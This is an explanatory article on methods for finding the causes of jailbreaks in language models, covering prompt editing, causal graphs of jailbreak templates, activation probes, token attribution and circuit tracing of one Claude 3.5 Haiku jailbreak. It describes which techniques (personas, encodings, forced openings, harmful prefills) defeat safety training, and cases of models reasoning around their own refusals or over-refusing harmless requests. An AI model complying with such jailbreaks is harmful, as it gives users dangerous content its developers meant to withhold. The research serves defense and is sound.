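# Finding the Causes of Jailbreaks in Language Models: What Investigators Can Trace and Where They Stop

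## What counts as the cause of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a harmful request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in 2022. Developers have trained models to resist them ever since, but new ones keep working. It is hard to say why a particular jailbreak works, partly because there can be several correct explanations for the same failure. A person reading the conversation can point to the phrase that made the model comply. An engineer who can examine the model's internals will point to some part of the network, and someone with access to the training data may find the examples that taught the model to respond that way.

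Whether a model meets a modest safety standard called moderate alignment depends on how far people can take such explanations. Under this standard, jailbreaks still happen, but supervisors can find and repair their causes.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. The resulting base model will continue nearly any text, including harmful text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. Their safety-trained versions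 produced harmful answers to 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

The training in between usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, and for a harmful request the example is a refusal. Training raises the probability of each token of that refusal, given the request and the part of the refusal already written. Preference training works from comparisons instead. Its data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to human judgements of this kind and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss as the average of

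−log σ( β [ log( p(r|x) / p₀(r|x) ) − log( p(h|x) / p₀(h|x) ) ] )

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the refusal over the harmful answer by a wider margin than it did at the start.

Both steps shift the model's probabilities on the training examples rather than installing a rule against helping people cause harm. Developers hope the shift carries over to requests outside those examples, but in a jailbreak it does not. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack using a plain prompt, which asks for something the model has learned to avoid, and a modified prompt, which is meant to get an on-topic answer to the plain one anyway. The plain prompt is the control, because if the model answers it too, the modification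 does not explain the answer.

### Three places to look

The prompt is the easiest place to test for a cause, since anyone with chat access can edit it. Wei and colleagues gave 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It complied with one when asked plainly. It complied with seven when told to open its reply with a phrase that makes refusal an unlikely continuation, and with two when an ordinary greeting replaced that phrase. It complied with eight under a different instruction, which ruled out the usual wording of refusals, and with none when that instruction was reversed. With 32 requests, the difference between eight and none is decent evidence that the specific wording mattered, but the difference between seven and two is weak evidence.

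The cause can also be a component or pattern inside the model whose state makes the difference between refusing and answering. As a model processes a prompt, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The best-known candidate for a cause is a single direction in these activations along which refusal grows stronger or weaker.

Training data can also cause a jailbreak when the prompt contains no trick. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models given further reasoning training on ordinary maths or code began to reason their way around their own refusals, for example by assuming that the user had a benign purpose. These prompts have no wrapper to remove, so an investigator who looked only at prompts would not find the cause.

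*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works on explaining and fixing unsafe outputs. It groups the methods in much the same way, by training process, input tokens and model internals, but adds a category for models' explanations of their own behaviour.

### One failure, several true causes

An invented example shows how the three places relate. The model, the wrapper and all the numbers are made up.

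A model refuses a harmful request 98 times out of 100. A user wraps the request in fiction and asks for the answer in character, and refusals drop to 4 in 100. One investigator deletes the wrapper. A second keeps the wrapper and tries activation patching. She records one component's activations while the model refuses the plain request, then copies them into the run on the wrapped request. A third removes 2,000 fine-tuning examples in which the assistant stays in character whatever the story demands, and retrains the model. Each then tries the same fix on 200 other harmful requests, both in the same wrapper and in quite different kinds of wrappers.

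| Refusals, % (invented) | The original request | Other requests, same wrapper | Other requests, other wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| Wrapper deleted | 98 | 97 | 30 |
| Component patched | 91 | 62 | 35 |
| Retrained without the 2,000 examples | 95 | 93 | 71 |

Changing any one of the three suspects while holding the rest fixed mostly removes the failure on the original request. All three therefore pass a counterfactual test and count as causes, just as a match and dry grass are both causes of a fire. But there is no natural way to divide the blame among them. The wrapper lowered refusal by 94 points, and the three repairs restore 94, 87 and 91 points, which sum to 272. Assigning shares that sum to 100% requires a convention. One is the Shapley value, which Lee and colleagues list among the methods for both prompts and training data. It averages a factor's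 effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If the failure needs all three factors at once, each gets a third of the blame, which is fair in a sense but doesn't help someone decide what to fix.

The other columns are more useful for that. The wrapper is the trigger. It set off this failure, but deleting it does nothing for prompts that never contained it. A root cause is the earliest factor in the chain that, if changed, would have prevented this failure and others like it. The 2,000 examples are the best candidate, since retraining without them fixes nearly all the failures that use the same wrapper and many that don't. The patched component looks almost as good a candidate on this single case, but much worse across the whole class of failures.

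Whether the investigators have found the root cause depends on what "others like it" covers in that definition. They have found it if the class is limited to jailbreaks that use this wrapper. If the class is jailbreaks in general, something else is wrong as well, because 29% of the differently wrapped requests still get through after retraining. The search can also go further back, since somebody put those examples into the data, presumably because users like an assistant that can hold a character. A claim to have found the root cause is incomplete unless it specifies the class of failures and how far back the search was allowed to go.

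The same gap between case and class appeared in a real model. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But for each of their 32 requests, at least one of their 28 methods worked. After this training, Claude also refused a harmless control question under the same role-play prompts, so a high refusal rate after a repair may only mean that the model now refuses more of everything.

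### What would prove a cause

Correlation is the weakest evidence. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, may predict whether the model is about to refuse, and a search may turn up training examples that resemble a harmful output. Either correlation could be a by-product of the real cause. Lee and colleagues say that matching outputs to training examples by similarity finds related data but does not establish causality.

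Interventions inside the model are better because the investigator changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. But restoring refusal doesn't necessarily reveal what broke it, since a strong enough push towards refusal might stop a jailbreak whatever its cause. Patching is more specific than pushing because it copies activations from the model's own run on the plain request, though the combination of patched and unpatched parts may be a state that no real prompt would produce. Editing the prompt has a milder version of this problem. Lee and colleagues warn that deleting or masking tokens can create unnatural inputs and mislead the investigator, which is a reason to prefer swaps, such as the ordinary greeting, to deletion.

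The strongest way to prove that particular training examples caused a jailbreak is to retrain the model with those examples removed or changed. Careful investigators also retrain with an equal number of random examples removed for comparison, since any change to the data changes the model somewhat. Retraining a large model costs so much that investigators mostly estimate the result instead, for instance with influence functions. Lee and colleagues note that the assumptions behind these functions rarely hold for large language models. Outsiders usually cannot make even these estimates, because developers keep the data private.

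So the ranking from correlation through intervention to retraining applies only to claims about where a failure came from. Retraining shows that some examples mattered, but not how. Someone who wants a monitor that catches the failure as it happens may care more about how the examples led to it.

### Why jailbreaks exist at all

Single cases aside, several theories try to explain the whole phenomenon, and they put the root cause in different places.

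Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes, the first of which is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two objectives against the third. On their account, the instruction about the opening phrase works because training rewarded following harmless-looking instructions, and because a refusal would be a very odd continuation once the model has written the phrase. They think the root cause is likely the training objective rather than the dataset or the size of the model, since the objective used for that family of models rewards staying close to the base model even during safety training.

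Mismatched generalization, their other failure mode, arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training. A model learns abilities, such as reading an unusual encoding of text, that no refusal example covered. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests, GPT-4 complied with 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it could not read the input. GPT-4 was less safe on these prompts because it was more capable of reading them. This is the best single piece of evidence for the mismatch, and it suggests that scaling up will not solve the problem.

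Wei and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence was indirect. They could not see the weights or training data of the models they tested, so they inferred a cause in training from edits to prompts. Later papers still use their scheme. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for particular failures as still insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still aimed to test the second half of the scheme, on the hypothesis that tricks a model resists individually will succeed when combined.

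Qi and colleagues could go further because they had open models to work with. They claim that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. They took the base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and forced its replies to begin with a two-word refusal. The rate fell to 16.4%, and to 2.1% with a slightly longer apology. A model with no safety training therefore looks nearly safe if its opening words are supplied for it. They then compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was mostly in the first few tokens. When they gave the safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer to continue from, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

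Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Human writers don't produce examples that start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those reliably open with a refusal, training rarely includes a harmful answer already under way. To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that did start harmfully and then turn back, and it resisted several kinds of attack better. Of all the evidence for the general theories, this comes closest to the top of the ranking, because they changed the suspected cause in training and the failure shrank.

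Lyu and colleagues argue that training produces this shortcut because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They show that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position, which is the signal that changes the weights, is initially smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. This bound shrinks with ε, but in their measurements probabilities rise after the opening tokens without coming near certainty. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, but at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules nothing out. They call the measurements evidence for a soft version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the shortcut to gradients being concentrated on the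 early tokens, which gives Lyu and colleagues' explanation some support.

Safety training seems to be shallow by habit rather than by necessity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages that suppressed unsafe tokens much further into the answer than standard DPO did. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Qi and colleagues say that their account does not cover every vulnerability, and Prateek Mittal, one of them, told Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient. Lyu and colleagues go further and attribute the fault to a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which can sustain a harmful turn at any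 point in an answer, even after a long stretch of refusal.

A dispute from 2026 concerns what jailbreaks show about a model's aims. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbreaks are a case of inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up pursuing something other than what its training was meant to instil. (The reference entry *Inner Alignment* traces the term to a paper by Hubinger and colleagues.) The post argues by elimination, using requests that are unquestionably harmful. No annotator marked compliance with them as good, so the training signal was correct. The model seems to recognize that the content is harmful even while providing it, so ignorance doesn't explain the failure. The post concludes that the model learned narrow stand-ins for the rule, which hold on familiar prompts and fail on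 unusual ones.

A commenter on the post replied that this treats the model as a single agent. The commenter argued that a language model can play many characters, and that a role-play jailbreak gets a different character to answer without changing the well-behaved assistant's values. Some other jailbreaks, the commenter added, deceive the assistant with a false story, which shows that it is gullible rather than bad. A response to the comment argued that the model as a whole needs to be judged on its safety, whichever character is speaking.

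Part of that is a disagreement about what the word "model" refers to. The rest can be tested by experiment, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the average over the roles from the activations of the default assistant. The resulting direction measures how far the model is in its assistant mode. Pushing activations along it changed how readily the models took on other characters and how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded, and keeping activations within their normal range reduced harmful answers. The paper concludes that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. Because these results come from intervening on the activations, they show that persona shift is a cause of persona jailbreaks. They don't explain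 jailbreaks that put a request in an unusual encoding, which need not involve another character and which the narrow stand-ins account fits better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a probe can detect harmfulness in a model's internal state, at suitably chosen tokens, and that the signal gets clearer as a harmful answer continues. This is consistent with the post's premise that the model "knows" its answer is harmful, but a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. One participant in the thread pointed out that existing datasets of real jailbreaks could show how common each kind is, but nobody there did the count.

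### Who decides that a jailbreak happened

Every percentage so far depends on a judgment about whether an output was harmful. Wei and colleagues labelled their outputs by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Automatic judges make large experiments possible, but they disagree widely. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) reports a blind audit of 500 outputs from one small model, comparing hand labels with the verdicts of two automatic judges. By the hand labels, 14% of the outputs that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those that the HarmBench classifier flagged.

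Errors on that scale can produce a false diagnosis. Suppose a judge flags 100 answers to a wrapped prompt, but only 14 are harmful and the rest are rambling text that mentions the forbidden topic. An investigator patches a component, the rambling answers become clear refusals, and 86 flags disappear. She appears to have found the cause of 86% of the failures, but all 14 harmful answers remain. The two measured percentages come from a single small model and will differ elsewhere, so a fixed correction factor won't work, and someone has to read a sample of the outputs from before and after the change.

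## Prompt features: 35,000 jailbreak attempts on seven models

Wei and colleagues looked for causes by changing one part of a prompt at a time. This is slow for the templates that circulate online, which often contain a persona, a backstory, several rules and a list of steps, any of which might matter. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled the prompt features of thousands of jailbreaks and built a statistical system, Causal Analyst, to work out which features lead to harmful answers.

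The 35,000 attempts came from 100 templates, each a wrapper with a blank for the harmful request. Filling each template with each of 50 harmful queries produced 5,000 prompts. Each prompt went to GPT-4o and six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, three of them different sizes of Qwen. The templates fall into three families. Encryption templates disguise the text, hijacking templates force certain wording or change the task, and setting templates assign a role or a scenario.

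Pan and colleagues then described each prompt by 37 features. They used simple rules to count features such as length and the number of languages. GPT-4o judged the features that require reading, such as tone, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. A language model also gave every answer one or more of five labels: harmful, warning, refusing, guiding or neutral. The "harmful" label is broad. One of the paper's examples is a crude insult about a celebrity, so a cause of harmful answers in this dataset may not be a cause of dangerous ones.

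### Learning a causal graph from records

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable is a direct cause if changing it would change the effect even with every other variable in the graph held fixed. The graph in this study has 42 nodes, for the 37 prompt features and five answer labels.

The data are observational, meaning nobody varied one prompt feature while holding the others fixed. If longer templates get more harmful answers, length may be the cause, or templates with more steps may be both longer and more effective. An algorithm can check this by comparing templates with the same number of steps. If length no longer predicts harmful answers, the algorithm removes the arrow between the two from its causal graph. The PC algorithm, which Pan and colleagues ran for comparison, makes many such checks. Several graphs often fit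 the data equally well, so other methods add assumptions. DirectLiNGAM, their second comparison method, assumes linear effects and noise that does not follow a bell curve.

Causal Analyst uses a third method, DAG-GNN, which turns the search into an optimization problem. In its simplest, linear form, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise:

X = AᵀX + Z

Here X is the list of variables, A holds a weight for every possible arrow, and Z is the noise. DAG-GNN adds neural networks to allow for non-linear effects, then adjusts the weights until the graph reproduces the recorded data well. The arrows must not form a loop, since nothing can cause itself, and the method enforces this with the condition

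trace[(I + α A∘A)ᵐ] − m = 0

where m is the number of variables, α is a positive constant and A∘A is A with every entry squared. Raising the matrix to a power adds up the routes through the graph. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, picks up the routes that return to where they started, so the expression is zero only when there are none.

Finally, the method deletes weak arrows. Pan and colleagues give a default cut-off of 0.3, but the arrows in their worked example have weights between 0.012 and 0.037, so presumably they rescaled the weights or used a different cut-off. Before feeding in the labels, they combine them with a small language model's activations on the prompt, so a node called "Positive Character" represents a blend of the label and whatever other information the activations contain. A term in the training loss keeps the blend close to the label.

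They also restricted which arrows the search could consider. An arrow could run from a family to its subtypes but not the reverse, and no arrow could connect two families. These rules left 628 of the 1,764 possible arrows.

All three methods assume there is no hidden common cause. If something unrecorded affects both a prompt feature and the answer, an algorithm may draw an arrow between them even if the feature has no effect on the answer. Every query went into every template, so the choice of query cannot explain why some templates work better. But the template writer's skill could, because someone who knows what fools a model might give the persona an admirable character and also choose wording that none of the 37 labels records.

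The methods also need the prompt features to vary independently. If two features always appear together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and some of these features occur together by definition. For example, a template that scrambles the order of letters is a type of character encryption, which belongs to the encryption family, so all three labels should apply to it.

### The causes it named

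The finished graph has 213 arrows. For harmful answers, Pan and colleagues list five main direct causes:

- Encryption Type, the family label for disguised text
- Positive Character, which means that the prompt gives a persona idealized good traits
- Background Task, which means that the prompt implies certain circumstances
- Number of Task Steps
- Number of Background Info, the amount of added context

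They single out Positive Character and Number of Task Steps as primary contributors to jailbreaks. However, the list of main direct causes for harmful answers is identical to the list for answers containing a warning, and it shares four of its five entries with the list for refusals. Positive Character is a main direct cause of four of the five kinds of answer, and Background Task of all five. The overlap isn't a contradiction, because a prompt feature that makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely is a cause of both. But the lists don't give the direction of the effect, so a developer can't tell from them whether a positive character makes refusal more or less likely. Scrambled letter order is also missing from the list for harmful answers, although the text describes it as a direct driver of them.

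The graph has no node for the model, so it describes an average over all seven. A prompt feature that jailbreaks Baichuan2 but has no effect on GPT-4o would look like a moderate cause of jailbreaks in every model.

To validate the graph, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that prompt features no longer matched the answers, then learned a second graph. It had 78 arrows, and turning one graph into the other took 135 changes. The original graph had 213 arrows, exactly 135 more, so it must contain all 78. Those 78 may connect prompt features to each other, which shuffling the answers would leave intact. The arrows that disappeared seem to depend on a real association in the data. But shuffling destroys associations of every kind, so a graph of mere correlations would have passed the same test.

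Comparison with the other two algorithms provides somewhat better evidence. The PC graph lies entirely within the Causal Analyst graph, which lies within the DirectLiNGAM graph, so the arrows are not a quirk of one method. All three methods could still be wrong in the same way about a hidden common cause.

A successful defense could also support the diagnosis. Pan and colleagues trained a Guardrail Advisor to remove the wrapper and recover the underlying request, which cut the jailbreak success rate on their own data to about 5%. But removing the whole wrapper would help whichever prompt features caused the jailbreaks. They also report that the advisor recovers requests better with the causal graph than without it, scoring an average of 21.67 out of 100 for word overlap, compared with 16.23. The training prompt in their appendix contains only the user's prompt, so it is unclear how the graph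 helped.

### A hundred templates

The more serious problem is the sample size. Most of the 37 prompt features describe the template rather than the query inserted into it. The persona, steps and background stay the same whichever query is used, and Pan and colleagues compute vocabulary richness on the template alone, counting the blank for the query as one word. The labelling prompt for tone has a slot marked "query", so a few prompt features may also depend on the harmful request.

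Running 50 queries through one template therefore gives a better estimate of how well that template works, but it doesn't add a new combination of prompt features. Each model provides about 100 independent cases for studying which prompt features matter, rather than 5,000, and that is fewer than three templates per feature. Testing the other models adds little because they all received the same templates.

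Suppose, for example, that 12 templates have a positive character, and nine of those also have many steps. Only the other three can be used to measure the effect of a positive character without many steps. With 50 queries and seven models, those three produce 1,050 rows of data. Treating the rows as independent would give very high statistical confidence in a comparison based on just three templates, any of which might work for some other reason.

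Pan and colleagues ran the PC algorithm at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest correlation that is significant at that level depends on the number of independent rows: it is about 0.01 with 35,000 rows and about 0.2 with 100. DAG-GNN keeps or drops an arrow according to its weight, without a significance test.

The queries may matter less than the templates. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a security researcher who tested a set of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and noticed that the results depended more on the template than on the query.

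Pan and colleagues divided their data into 30,000 training and 5,000 validation cases by type of answer, so the same template could appear in both. The classifier that predicts the type of answer did well on the validation cases, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but this may be partly because it recognized templates from the training data. Holding out entire templates would have been a good way to check this.

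### Attacks the probes had not seen

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, did hold out whole attack methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open-weight models. (They count 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500.) They trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, rather than from labels on the text. When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were right over 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

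They then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Linear probes' average accuracy on the omitted method ranged from 41% on Qwen to 79% on Ministral. Small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns, ranged from 51% to 74%. No type of probe averaged better than 64% on the four models other than Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

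Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features inside the model. But the probes may instead have learned to recognize each attack and associate it with its success rate, which wouldn't help them predict whether a new attack will work. Under either explanation, good predictions on familiar attacks are weak evidence of a general cause. The result doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, because a positive character could help many attacks even if each affects the activations differently, but they would need to show this on new templates. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes are too simple to detect.

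They then tested interventions on the models' activations, using 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, the five models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Pushing activations towards what the small neural network associated with failed jailbreaks lowered this to 4.8%, and pushing the other way raised it to 41.0%. With linear probes, the figures were 15.2% and 27.8%. The probes had clearly captured something that affects compliance, but these requests had no jailbreak wrapper, so the experiment does not show that any particular attack works this way.

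### Blaming single words

Explaining one particular jailbreak looks easier, since an investigator can score each word of the prompt. The simplest method is to remove a word and see what happens. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, replaced each token in turn with neutral padding and scored it as

effect of token i = | judge(x) − judge(x with token i replaced) |

where the judge gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. They tried this on three open-weight models with two kinds of jailbreak, all of which had worked. For prompts that an algorithm had optimized token by token, replacing a single token was usually enough to stop the attack, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 24% and 30%. For jailbreaks written in fluent prose, 64% to 72% still worked whichever token they replaced.

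Even those figures may overstate the method's success. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as stopped if any one replacement stopped it, so a 300-token prompt had 300 chances to fail by accident. Also, some of the highest-scoring tokens in the optimized prompts were formatting markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which are not part of the attack's wording.

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly, without deleting anything. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses such a method to measure how far an added instruction influenced the first ten tokens of an answer. The difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts was clearest at the first token, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer.

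A plain gradient can miss a word whose effect has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a blank baseline e′ and moving in K steps to the real prompt e, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂g/∂eᵢ, evaluated at e′ + (k/K)(e − e′)

The scores add up approximately to the total change in the output g, so what they explain depends on the choice of g. *JailNewsBench* (2026) applies the method to jailbreaks that produce fake news, using a judge model's harm score as g. Its scores therefore show which words influenced the judge, which may not be the words that made the target model comply.

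All of these methods struggle when words act jointly. Take a prompt with two suspicious phrases, whose strengths a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If either phrase is enough for the jailbreak, its success is a + b − ab. If it needs both, its success is ab. With both phrases present, the methods give these scores:

| | Deleting one phrase | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
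| Either phrase is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both phrases are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

In the first case, deletion and plain gradients miss both phrases, although the two together are the entire cause. Integrated gradients find both phrases but give them the same scores in either case, even though an investigator has to remove both to stop the jailbreak in the first case and only one in the second. Fluent jailbreaks probably contain a lot of this redundancy, since they tend to make the same point in several ways. Testing combinations of words would reveal it, but a 200-word prompt has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Some researchers instead look inside the model for a small set of changes that explains a single jailbreak, as in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026).

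### What experts made of an editing tool

Editing whole parts of a prompt also reduces the number of combinations. Feng and colleagues built JailbreakLens for this in 2024. The tool uses GPT-4 to sort the sentences of a template into eight types, such as scene, persona and output rules. The user can delete a part, rephrase it or switch it for another type, then rerun the prompt and compare the answers. (JailbreakScope, a study of circuits inside models, also appeared as a preprint under the title *JailbreakLens* (2024).)

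In a case study, a researcher who had helped design the tool used it on role-play templates for GPT-3.5. Deleting or switching the persona description weakened one strong template much more than changing any other part, and he found the same in some other templates. Pan and colleagues also found that the persona matters, but the two studies differ on which kind. The descriptions that Feng and colleagues collected mostly portray someone free of ethical constraints, whereas Causal Analyst identified a positive character. Both findings could be right for their own templates and models, but a developer choosing examples for safety training would still want to know which kind of persona to include.

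Six outside experts then tried the tool in sessions of about 90 minutes. All said it made jailbreak prompts easier to understand, and one liked that it helped focus effort on the critical parts of a prompt. But one thought the keyword display would be less useful with only a few prompts, and another needed time to learn the display of prompt parts. A third corrected some of the automatic judgments of harm but found the next round no more accurate. In separate tests, GPT-4 classified about 80% of sentences by type correctly. It also judged about 80% of answers correctly, or 90% after experts added criteria for each question.

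These interviews are decent evidence that security researchers found the tool useful, but no evidence that it led anyone to the right cause, because the experts explored freely and nobody gave them a jailbreak with a known cause.

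## Internal computation: one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Editing a prompt can show which parts of it matter, but not what the model does with them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku during a single jailbreak, from the first word of the answer to the eventual refusal. They did the work at Anthropic, which released the model in October 2024. The model is now old and was Anthropic's lightweight one even then, so its internals may be a poor guide to those of current models.

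The prompt hides the word for a weapon from the model until the model has written it. When a user asked directly how to make the weapon, Haiku refused at once. Given the jailbreak, it wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it started and why it didn't stop sooner.

### A copy of the model with readable parts

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This makes single neurons hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses features instead. A feature usually responds to something narrower, such as a word, a topic or a kind of request, and researchers label it by reading texts on which it is active. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on a typical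 token.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how this works. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The method replaces only the neurons. At layer l, the features read the incoming activations xₗ, and features from that layer and all earlier ones jointly reconstruct what the neurons would have produced:

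aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here aₗ lists how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. W and D are tables of weights. The researchers train them to make the reconstruction ŷₗ close to the neurons' real output, with a penalty for having many features active at once.

The copy is imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the copy picked the same next token as the original only half the time, on a sample that left out the easiest tokens.

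To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, but the copy may still reach that output in a different way.

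### From a graph to a hypothesis

An attribution graph shows how the corrected copy arrived at one token of its answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the first feature and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. Causal Analyst inferred its arrows from statistical patterns across thousands of prompts, whereas these come from the model's own weights on a single prompt.

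Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal feature receives a total input of 10. Features for dangerous requests supply 7, features for dialogue supply 1, and an error term supplies the other 2. An investigator can trace the first two contributions further back towards the prompt. The error term has no label and no arrows leading into it, so the investigator cannot trace the remaining fifth of the input any further.

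Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues make all the weights positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They then add up the routes of every length between each pair of nodes:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A now stands for the whole table of scaled weights and I is the identity matrix. Nodes with little total influence on the output can go. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

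That diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on the model itself. In one harmless example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that it was using the intermediate step. The method resembles activation patching, but it changes labelled features rather than whole components.

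Ameisen and colleagues checked how well a graph predicts the results of such tests. They compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of switching the first one off, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

### Why the model began to answer

In the graph for the plain request, features for the weapon and for the word "make" together activated features for making that weapon. These activated features for dangerous requests, which in turn activated a general group of features for harmful requests and refusals. That group raised the probability of the word that usually begins a refusal.

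The jailbreak interrupted this chain twice. In the graph, separate paths each raised the probability of one piece of the dangerous word, and no feature combined the pieces. The model therefore wrote the word without activating a feature for the weapon that could have triggered a refusal.

Once the word was part of the answer, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions became active, but features for making the weapon did not. The two most plausible features for harm or refusal rose to only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached on the plain request. The model produced the next few words, which restated the request, mainly by copying and following grammar. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's attention had failed to connect the weapon with the request to make something.

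*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested this by switching on one of the missing features at the dangerous word, and reports that the model then opened with a refusal 85% of the time. Activating features for the weapon in general, at a range of strengths, raised the probability of refusal only to 6%.

This is good evidence because the comparison rules out the possibility that any strong push towards the subject would have caused a refusal. But they set the feature to ten times the activity it reached later in the same answer, which is far from normal operation. The intervention also worked only when they let the attention patterns change, so the feature affects the refusal partly through something the graph leaves out.

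The explanation may also apply to very few other jailbreaks. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced one innocuous word in the disguise with another, the model refused with high probability soon after restating the request. It is hard to call something a root cause if such a small change to the prompt makes the model refuse earlier.

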